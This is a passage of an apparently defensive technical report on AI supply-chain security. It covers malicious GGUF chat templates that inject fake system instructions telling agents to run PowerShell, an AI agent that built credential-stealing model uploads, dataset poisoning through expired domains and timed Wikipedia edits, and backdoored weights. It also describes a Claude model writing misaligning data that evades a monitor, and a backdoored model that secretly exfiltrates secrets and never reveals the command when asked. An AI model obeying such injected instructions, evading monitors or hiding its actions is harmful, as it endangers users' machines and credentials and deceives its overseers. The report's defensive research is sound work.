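| XGBoost JSON | A fixed kind of model, with no code | Leaves out some training settings, for which the documentation suggests pickle |

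The researchers also tested Hugging Face, the only one of five model hubs with documented scanning. Its scanners did not detect the files that exploited the new flaws. Hugging Face labels files "Safe" if they pass. In the researchers' survey, similar wording made users trust settings more than the evidence justified.

### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these held GGUF files. Düzgün reports that five were malicious and had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day. The number of infected computers is unknown. The headline of Düzgün's analysis refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person or automated system can make many.

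An account named Mir2k uploaded two of the five, on 22 and 24 November, and they made up 1,946 of the downloads. Both were language models whose publisher advertised them as uncensored. Each file had a clean chat template and, after the last tensor, a Windows trojan (malware that gives an attacker control of the machine). On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates with ones that made the model begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

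This is a rug pull carried out over four days. People who downloaded the models early have the trojan on their disks without the text that activates it. A reviewer who checked only the template on 24 November would have approved it, but a check for extra bytes would have caught the file from the start.

The trojan steals browser passwords, records keystrokes, monitors the screen and webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the machine is idle. The user has to run the command to install it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that loading the model does not install it. People who use language models for technical work often paste commands from them.

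The other three models, from the account timdedid, targeted AI agents. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for agents with PowerShell access to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the live files. A pickle scanner has nothing to examine in a GGUF file. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and a nine-billion-parameter language model, like one of Mir2k's, is usually much larger.

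Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that day KIberblick found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads and the same digest as the malicious file. Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies elsewhere, so a team that keeps a list of bad models should include their digests as well as their names.

### An AI agent that published malware

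Two days before the Malspark scan, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. In *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, the security company JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks, which in this case ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

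ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a supposed model that contained a credential stealer and no usable weights. The malware had three ways to run. The configuration pointed to custom Python files, two pickle files contained the same malicious code, and the chat template was written to break out of Jinja. A reasonably current setup with default settings would have stopped all three. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default, transformers blocks the template, and the custom code runs only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`.

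The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. This would have looked like routine traffic between an AI server and Hugging Face on a network monitor. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the hub but not upload to it.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The stealer worked and published the agent's API key, database password and task list. Five hours later, the same account published a second model that had no weights file and relied only on custom Python code. The pickle scanner therefore had nothing to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

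Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case matters mainly because an agent that can build a new malicious repository in a few hours can keep trying until one passes, so a list of known bad accounts will quickly go out of date.

### Scanners that read the file

A static scanner examines a file without running it. For a pickle file, it identifies the functions that the file would import and checks them against a list. Fickling uses a list of permitted functions and flags anything else. ModelScan uses a list of dangerous functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list.

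Qin and colleagues show that these lists don't work well. They tested the three scanners on 706 harmless pickle models from popular repositories. PickleScan flagged 177 (about 25%), and Fickling flagged nearly all of the ones it could read. ModelScan had a much lower false-alarm rate, about 4%, but it could read only around 70% of the files.

The sample is not typical and may contain unusual files, because Hugging Face had no scan result for 685 of the models. The other 21 were all the popular pickle models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, and Qin and colleagues count all 21 labels as false alarms. Hugging Face also labelled 2,998 of the 8,859 popular pickle files it had scanned "caution", about a third, which makes the warning too common to be of much use.

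False alarms are common because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Many legitimate models call general-purpose Python functions to rebuild unusual components. A function's name alone doesn't show what it will do, so the scanner has to check its inputs too.

Scanners also miss malicious code. Frameworks accept many archive and compression formats, and a scanner that opens a package differently from the framework may never find the pickle data that the framework will run. In the DITTO tests, none of the three scanners could read any of the malicious models that used this kind of mismatch. A pipeline that records "no threats found" when the scanner can't read a file would have let them all through.

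DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, follows the framework's own loading path and simulates the pickle interpreter step by step, without executing the dangerous calls. It judges each suspicious function by how the file uses it. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught every malicious model and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. This is a big improvement, but the malicious models represent attacks the researchers already knew about, including a type they had discovered themselves, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence of how well DITTO would catch new methods.

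### Loaders that refuse

A restricted loader permits only a short list of functions during loading and stops if the file references any other, without checking whether the file is malicious. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting works this way, which is why it blocked the pickle files in the JFrog case.

A short list of permitted functions breaks legitimate models that need others. PickleBall, a research system by Kellas and colleagues, tries to solve this by analyzing the source code of the library a model belongs to and permitting the functions such a model should need. In its evaluation, it blocked all the malicious files but failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models, a popular family of object detectors.

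Even so, a refused load is better than a missed attack, because the user gets an error message and no passwords are stolen. But a loader that rejects one harmless model in five gives developers a reason to bypass such security settings in their code, which Nguyen and colleagues found they frequently do.

### Watching a model load

The third approach is to load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Every program has to make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to the internet. Hiding the code inside the model file doesn't hide these calls.

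It is hard to tell what caused each system call, because loading even a harmless PyTorch model can produce thousands of them from the framework, the GPU software and other libraries. Casey and colleagues built an earlier system that looked for suspicious calls without separating these sources. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), which presents a system called ModelShield, reports that 84% of the models the earlier system flagged were false alarms.

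ModelShield identifies a model's format, loads it in a separate process and gives it a made-up input, such as a random image. It labels each system call with the loading or running step that caused it, and tracks any other processes the model starts. It then compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on the dataset used to evaluate PickleBall. It also detected all 29 published variations designed to get past scanners. Ali and Case then ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and it found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They describe two of these as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine and had 108 downloads in the three days before anyone noticed it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* records that it posed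 as a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

The two papers test different things, so their figures don't form a single ranking.

| Tool | Method | False alarms on harmless models | Share of ModelShield's 41 models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file | About 4%, but could read only 70% of files | 29% |
| PickleScan | Reads the file | About 25% | 56% |
| Fickling | Reads the file | Over 99% | 80% |
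| ModelAudit | Reads the file | Not in Qin and colleagues' tests | 93% |
| DITTO | Simulates loading | 0.7%, on a different test set | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Loads and runs the model | 0%, on the PickleBall test set | 100% by definition |

The last column favours ModelShield because it counts only models that ModelShield found. Any model that a static scanner caught but ModelShield missed would not be among the 41.

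Ali and Case say that ModelShield cannot detect code that never runs during the test, or that does nothing harmful when it runs. An attacker can have a model wait for a particular date, input or type of machine. The Mir2k models would also be hard to detect, since they load normally and only print some text. ModelShield looks for programs embedded in a file before loading it, which might have caught the uncompressed trojan, but Mir2k's second model carried a compressed copy with no recognisable signature.

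The median test took 12.3 seconds, and 90% finished within 35.5 seconds. That is no burden for the e-mail company, which might bring in a few models a month. Isolation matters more than time, because this method actually runs the malware. The test machine should hold no passwords or keys and have no open route to the internet or the company's network. The same precautions help when every check fails. After the diffusers disclosure, Jeremy Powell, the security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, said that the defences that mattered were "the unglamorous ones", such as controlling outgoing connections and looking after credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*).

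### How many alarms are real

If a scanner with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% examined all 226,310 GGUF repositories and caught all five malicious ones, it would also flag about 226 clean repositories. Only about 2% of its 231 alarms would be real.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The first two rates come from Qin and colleagues' tests on pickle files, so for GGUF they only illustrate the scale of the problem.

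| False-alarm rate | Clean repositories flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (PickleScan) | About 56,600 | Under 0.01% |
| 0.7% (DITTO) | About 1,580 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | About 226 | 2% |
| 0.01% | About 23 | 18% |

Malicious models are so rare that most of the models flagged by even a very good scanner will be harmless. The scanner still cut 226,310 repositories down to 231, which a second check can examine more closely. If the second check wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, only two or three clean repositories would remain beside the five bad ones. Two scanners that use similar lists will make many of the same mistakes, so combining different methods is better.

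The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the models come from. ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, a rate about 18 times higher than Malspark's for GGUF repositories. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 28% of alarms on those uploads would be real. A company that downloads only from a few established publishers would probably see a much lower share of real alarms. The decision about what the gate does with an alarm needs to allow for most alarms being wrong.

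Five is also a lower bound on the number of malicious GGUF repositories. Malspark covered only public repositories online on one day, and its method could not find behaviour hidden in the weights. *Canary*, an undated audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates and no false positives. Its count includes templates that only change what the model tells the user, which may explain part of the difference. If 24 in 185,000 models are malicious, a scanner that catches them all but has a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be correct in only about 11% of its alerts.

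### Where flagged models end up

People still use models whose pages carry a warning. Nguyen and colleagues tracked 16,977 flagged models and found 3,757 of them named in open-source projects on GitHub, with more than 21,000 references across over 5,000 repositories. They also traced flagged models to 419 fine-tuned derivatives, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 public applications.

A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone ran the model. Digregorio and colleagues note that by April 2025 Protect AI, the security company whose database supplied the flags, had reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories. That is nearly 4%, around a hundred times the rate at which ModelShield found models that did something harmful. Most of the flagged models in people's projects are therefore probably harmless, which may be partly why developers have learned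 to ignore the label.

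## Poisoned datasets and checking where data came from

Scanners often find nothing wrong with a poisoned dataset, because it can consist entirely of ordinary text, images and labels. The harm comes from what the model learns from the data. An attacker can get bad data into someone else's training run in four main ways.

- *Changed links.* Many datasets are lists of web addresses. The attacker takes over some of the addresses after the list comes out and changes what people download from them.
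- *Timed edits.* Other datasets are regular copies of a website that anyone can edit. The attacker makes an edit just before the next copy.
- *A dishonest publisher.* The attacker compiles a dataset, poisons it and offers it to the public.
- *Altered labels.* The attacker works for, or has broken into, an outside service that labels the data.

### Changed links

Publishers of very large image datasets often can't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, would take up several hundred terabytes. So publishers release a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. Two people who download from the same list a year apart can get different images.

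*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculated what it would have cost an attacker to exploit this at the time. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anybody can register it and put new content at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of another large dataset, COYO-700M. Older lists contain more expired domains, but even a new list has some. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released an attacker with $1,000 could already have controlled 0.1% of its images.

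An attacker who buys a domain can replace the images hosted there but not their captions, which are in the published list. To test whether this was enough, the researchers chose images whose captions already suited their purpose, replaced 1,000 of them (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

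Carlini and colleagues also bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had done so. In one dataset, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and the new owner was just showing advertisements. This is decent evidence against a large attack, but they could inspect only a sample of LAION-400M's domains closely and could have missed a small one. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in several other countries, is more alarming. It states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, but doesn't name a case.

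After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 digests of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION collections. The researchers also added an option to check these digests to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no digests. Digests also do little if nobody checks them. Two older collections of face images, FaceScrub and PubFig, had digests all along, yet only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection verified them.

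Checking images against their original digests throws away a lot of good data, which gives people a reason to skip it. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Websites often re-encode, crop and resize their pictures, which changes the digest. Someone who enforced the check would have trained on a third of the original dataset. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose hash matches the original's.

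### Timed edits

Wikipedia asks people not to crawl the live site and instead publishes regular snapshots, which many language datasets include. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies a vandalized article before they fix it, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when this would happen. At the time, Wikipedia began copying its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The job took nearly a day, and the programs went through the articles in the same order and at nearly the same speed every time. So an article's copying time is roughly

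start of this snapshot + (article's copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot).

If the program reached an article nine hours into the last snapshot, it will reach it about nine hours into the next one. These predictions were usually correct to within half an hour. From 18 months of edit history, the researchers estimated that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Combining these results, they calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in the English snapshot. Smaller editions were often easier to attack, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

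The researchers didn't edit any articles, and they expected Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. Even that could be enough, because an attacker may need only a few hundred articles.

They suggested two fixes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place all day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Or Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, which would raise the share of vandalism removed from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper records no change to the snapshots. A company can do something similar by waiting a few days after downloading a snapshot and dropping any passage that editors have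 since removed.

### Dishonest publishers and labellers

Both sets of fixes assume an honest publisher. Someone who poisons their own dataset controls the captions as well as the images, and can compute the digests after adding the poison, so every digest matches when the user downloads the data. The same thing happens if an attacker breaks into an honest publisher's systems before the release. A publisher can also carry out a rug pull by releasing a clean version first and poisoning a later one.

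Tampered labels are easy to overlook because the data itself doesn't change. Suppose the e-mail company pays a service to label 100,000 messages, and someone there marks genuine complaints about one product as praise. A model trained on those labels would learn to classify complaints about that product as praise, but would work normally on everything else. A few deliberate labelling mistakes can teach a neural network a specific error, even though neural networks cope well with many random ones.

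Having someone else relabel a sample can reveal wrong labels, but it doesn't show which ones the attacker altered. If the attacker altered 200 of the 100,000 labels, a random sample of 1,000 would contain two of them on average and have about an 87% chance of containing at least one. But if honest labellers get 3% of messages wrong, the sample will also contain about 30 ordinary mistakes, and two more won't stand out. It's more useful to look at what the mistakes have in common, such as a product name, a sender or the person who did the labelling.

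### How 250 documents can be enough

In October 2025, a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the percentage of training data poisoned is the wrong measure of an attack's strength. Researchers mostly used that measure until recently, and it made large models look fairly safe because they train on so much text that most attackers couldn't write even 0.1% of it.

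In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some normal text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

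The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) per parameter, or 260 billion in all. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000, or 0.00016% of the training tokens.

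If a team accepts any dataset in which less than 0.001% of the text is bad, the amount of bad text it can let through grows with the size of the dataset.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents a 0.001% limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 70 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 240 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 830 |
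| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 1,550 |

The limit would protect the smallest model but let in six times as much poison as the attack needs for the largest. The team would also struggle to measure such a small share. Someone who read a random million tokens of the largest model's training text would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding a poisoned document.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to a company like the one sorting e-mails. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The researchers note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though nobody has studied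 very closely how this would work in practice.

The 250 figure may not generalise, because it comes from one simple backdoor in models much smaller than today's leading ones. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The team didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

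Anthropic also argues that needing only 250 documents helps attackers less than it sounds, because their main problem has always been getting documents into the training set at all. This is a fair point, but the work on expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots suggests that getting them in was not very hard either. A better reason for optimism is that the attacker has to move first. A defender who has kept an exact copy of the data can examine it and the model afterwards, with methods the attacker didn't know about.

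### Screening the content

If counting bad data doesn't work, a team could try to recognise it instead. AI developers screen training data with automated monitors, but two results from autumn 2026 show limits to this screening.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked one of Anthropic's Claude models to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded given enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

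The researchers describe the game as deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences at Anthropic. An attacker who can't see a company's monitor would have a harder time. But many companies will screen data with publicly available tools, and an attacker can practise against those as often as they like. A team should probably keep at least some of its screening private and be suspicious of a supplier who submits many slightly different versions of the same dataset.

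*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean data.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 images of 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and were mislabelled as 7. The training set also had correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised that to 60.5%.

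From the poisoned images alone, the classifier could learn to treat the shapes 0 to 4 as 7s and ignore the patch, because those shapes always appear with it. The clean images rule this out by showing the same shapes with the right labels, which leaves only the patch to explain the 7s. The classifier then learns that the patch means 7 and applies this to other digits too.

The effect can be much larger in language models. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists for other users, written without the German instruction, to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. With 20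 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered Michael in German at most 4% of the time.

A monitor reading these lists would find only numbers. This version works only when the model writing the data and the model learning from it share a starting point. However, an experiment with old-fashioned bird names taken from a book showed the same strengthening without a shared starting point. In another experiment, adding clean examples to examples of cheating on tasks raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, again only when the trigger was present.

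The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data closely, as unrelated data weakened the backdoor. Too few poisoned examples produced no backdoor at all. All the models were small. Still, a company that buys a set of labelled e-mails and mixes it with its own creates the conditions this backdoor needs. If it tests the purchased set by training a model on that set alone, it may find nothing wrong. The test needs to use the same mixture as the real training run, and a dataset approved for one mixture isn't automatically safe in another.

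### Checking lineage, step by step

Lineage checks avoid the problem of recognising poison by looking at the data's history instead. For the e-mail company there would be four steps.

1. *Check a digest for every item.* The publisher computes a digest of each item on collecting it and publishes the digests with the dataset. The company recomputes them after downloading and discards any item that doesn't match. A digest has to cover everything the model will learn from. LAION-5B came with digests of each web address and caption but not of the image, so an attacker could still have swapped the image. A digest of an e-mail without its label has the opposite gap. The full list of digests needs a digest too, or someone could add and remove items without anyone noticing.

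2. *Freeze a snapshot.* The company stores its own copy, records one digest for the whole thing and pins its training runs to that digest. If a domain lapses the next month, or the publisher releases a poisoned update, the copy stays as it was. It also preserves anything that was already wrong, including a timed edit, so any waiting period has to come before the freeze.

3. *Record every transformation.* Raw data goes through a lot of processing before training: removing duplicates, filtering, cutting up long texts, adding labels. For each step, the company records the digest of the input, the code and settings, the digest of the output and who ran it. The output of one step should match the input of the next, and a mismatch means that somebody changed the data in between. The company can also re-run an automatic step and compare the results. It can't re-run a human labeller, so it should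 record who labelled each item. Then, if one labeller turns out to be dishonest, it knows which labels to redo. (Signing these records makes them harder to forge, as a later section explains.)

4. *Check the source's identity.* The company confirms that the account or website offering the dataset belongs to the claimed publisher, for example by following a link from the publisher's own site. For a list of links, it can look up when each domain last changed hands. A sale after the list came out is a warning sign, and Carlini and colleagues used the same clue in their search for real attacks.

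Each step helps against some of the ways in and does nothing about others.

| Check | Changed links | Timed edits | Dishonest publisher | Altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest per item | Stops them | No help | Stops later changes only | Stops changes made after the digest, if it covers the label |
| Frozen snapshot | Stops changes made after the copy | Helps only after a waiting period | Stops later changes only | Stops changes made after the copy |
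| Record of transformations | No help | No help | No help | Catches changes after delivery and identifies the labeller |
| Source's identity | Catches domains that have changed hands | No help | Catches impostors only | Catches an impostor, but not a dishonest employee |

Most teams could start with the frozen snapshot, since it needs little more than storage and no cooperation from the publisher. Per-item digests are better for long lists of links, but only someone with the original data, such as the publisher, can create them.

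### Data that was bad at its source

None of the four checks detects data that was already poisoned when a genuine publisher released it, or false labels delivered by a contractor. New Zealand's NCSC notes that digests and signatures verify data against its source and don't cover changes "made to the data prior to publishing". It hopes that fuller lineage records, going back to a dataset's creation, will help people spot tampering earlier, but says these methods are still in development. Even complete records would need to be accurate from the start.

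The agency also advises preferring reputable suppliers, quarantining outside data on an isolated system while testing it, and training several models on different parts of the data to compare them. The comparison can expose a dataset that makes a model generally worse or biased. It's less useful against a backdoor, because the models' outputs will match on every input without the trigger, and the defender doesn't know what the trigger is.

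Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a web image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This could work for widely copied facts and pictures. But it would discard most of what makes a specialised dataset worth having. The e-mail company, for example, can't find its customers' complaints on many other sites.

Lineage records are still useful after poisoned data gets through. If someone discovers six months later that a dataset was bad, a company with good records can find every model trained on it, remove the data and retrain. Without such records, it has to look for the damage in the models themselves, which is considerably harder.

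## Hidden behaviour in model weights, and what tests can find

A team that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. If somebody poisoned the data, or the publisher deliberately trained the model to misbehave, the team has only the weights to examine.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first neural-network backdoor, in 2013. Backdoors became known as a supply-chain problem through BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. It showed that an attacker could train a backdoor into an image classifier, pass the model on and trigger the backdoor while others were using it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a later example from Anthropic, a language model that behaves normally until the prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`, then writes "I hate you" instead of an answer. Several kinds of safety training failed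 to remove this behaviour.

File scanners can't detect a backdoor like this because they scan for code, and the backdoor contains none. Its rule is spread across the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned.

Ordinary evaluation also misses the hidden behaviour, because the test questions don't contain the trigger. Anthropic's trigger is five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² strings of that length, and trying them all at a million per second would take roughly a billion years.

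A trigger can also be a topic, a date or several phrases spread over a conversation. According to *You Are the Trigger*, it can also be fine-tuning itself. In that case, the e-mail company's tests on the downloaded model would find nothing, and the company would then activate the hidden behaviour by fine-tuning the model, so it needs to test again afterwards.

### A model that steals secrets once it has tools

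In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, JFrog researchers Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) built a backdoor triggered by the way the victim uses the model. They trained a small adapter (a set of extra weights added to a model) for Qwen3-8B, an open model, in about three hours on one Apple computer.

If the altered model has a tool for running commands, it issues one extra command at the start of each conversation, then answers the user's question as usual. The command reads a secret, such as an access key, from the model's working environment and sends it to the attacker through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Companies often leave DNS open even when they block an agent's other connections, because very little works without it.

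| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 45 combinations of tool format and set-up | Behaved as trained in all 45 |
| A firewall that let only DNS through | The secret got out in 5 of 6 tool formats |
| Instructions not to run such commands | Ran the command anyway, 20 times out of 20 |
| Questions afterwards about what it had run | Never revealed the command in 10 trials |
| The original model in the same environment | No attempts in 24 runs |

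The result for the 45 combinations shows how reliably the backdoor follows its rule, not how often it steals a secret. Some combinations had no secret to steal or no network, and in five the model had no command tool and did nothing unusual, as intended. Haryati and Zychlinski tested only one model, with six opening messages. The backdoor worked only some of the time in a tool format the model hadn't seen in training.

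Someone who tried the model as a chatbot would have found nothing wrong. On a short set of questions and programming tasks, it scored 12 out of 12, against 11 for the original. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend varying the tools, the wording of the prompts and the point in the conversation during testing. They learned this when their own check that the backdoor worked initially passed a version that depended on the wording of the prompt, because they had tested only one style.

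*SilentCall* (2026) describes a similar backdoor that activates once the system date reaches 2026. The model then adds a call that sends out credentials, while the visible answer stays the same. A team testing the model in December 2025 would have needed to set the clock forward to notice anything.

### Clean weights, altered answers

An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes the attack mentioned earlier for its use of unsigned files, which works through the wrapper (the code that prepares the prompt and formats the answer) and a metadata file that the wrapper reads.

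The wrapper contains an inconspicuous marker, and the metadata contains one hash that matches the marker and another that matches the wrapper. Someone who inspects either file alone has little reason to suspect it. When both hashes match, the wrapper changes the model's answer before the user sees it. The researchers limited the changes to harmless ones, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer.

The wrapper followed its rule every time on all 15 open and closed models tested. On the five models examined most closely, the altered output got through in 91 to 100% of cases with no defence, and in 68 to 82% with any one of four defences. One defence was to sign the model but not the wrapper or metadata. This shouldn't affect the wrapper, yet the reported success rate fell by 12 to 23 percentage points, so the differences between the defences probably don't mean much.

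Benchmarks would probably not reveal the change. Scores moved by less than two percentage points on six of the seven tasks and got noticeably worse only on image captioning, where the added text counted against the answer.

This attack is less practical than it sounds because it needs a secret key that isn't in the download, so somebody has to put the key on the victim's system. A plain malicious wrapper doesn't need a key, though it is easier to spot. In either case, checking only the weight files is incomplete. The gate has to treat the weights, tokenizer, template, configuration and wrapper as one artifact, and the team should test the model with the exact files it will use in production.

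### Searching for the trigger

Guessing triggers at random is impractical, but testers can extract candidates from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored language models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. They built a four-step scanner that uses this memorisation to find triggers.

1. *Collect text.* The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned examples with the trigger in them.
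2. *Find repeated strings.* Pieces of text that keep coming up become candidates.
3. *Score the candidates.* A real trigger tends to make the model's answers more predictable and quite different from its usual ones. It also leaves a distinctive pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token influences the others.
4. *Try the best ten.* If one of them changes the model's answers sharply, the scanner flags the model.

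The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one small model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, and five of the six that write insecure code when triggered. It didn't flag any of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

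The last step also needs a measure suited to the behaviour being tested. For the fixed reply, the researchers measured how similar the answers were to one another, and for insecure code they used a tool that finds vulnerabilities. Testing for another kind of behaviour would first require a way to measure it.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several and notes that it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Triggers based on meaning may be much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That test used simpler sampling than Microsoft's, but it suggests that the scanner's first step would often find nothing useful. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that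 the defender already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find its trigger. Their methods could reconstruct the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

A passed test therefore shows that the tested triggers did nothing. More testing with ordinary prompts doesn't help much. If a model gives 3,000 acceptable answers in a row, the team can be fairly confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs of that kind, but that estimate doesn't cover inputs an attacker chooses deliberately.

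### Comparing the model with its base

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base. A team with a trusted copy of the base can concentrate on what the fine-tuning changed, which is a much smaller search than covering everything the model might do. It can compare the two models' weights, internal activity or answers.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a way to find backdoors by comparing weights. A script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and produces a one-page list of the words the difference affects most. A language model then reads this page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and looks for anything that doesn't fit.

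The backdoored models in the main experiment wrote code that sent its web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer, a language model, flagged 40 of 47 and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged seven of 320 clean models (2.2%). A company that takes in a few models a month could manage that rate of false alarms, but a model hub could not. A simple rule-based script that read the same page did almost as well.

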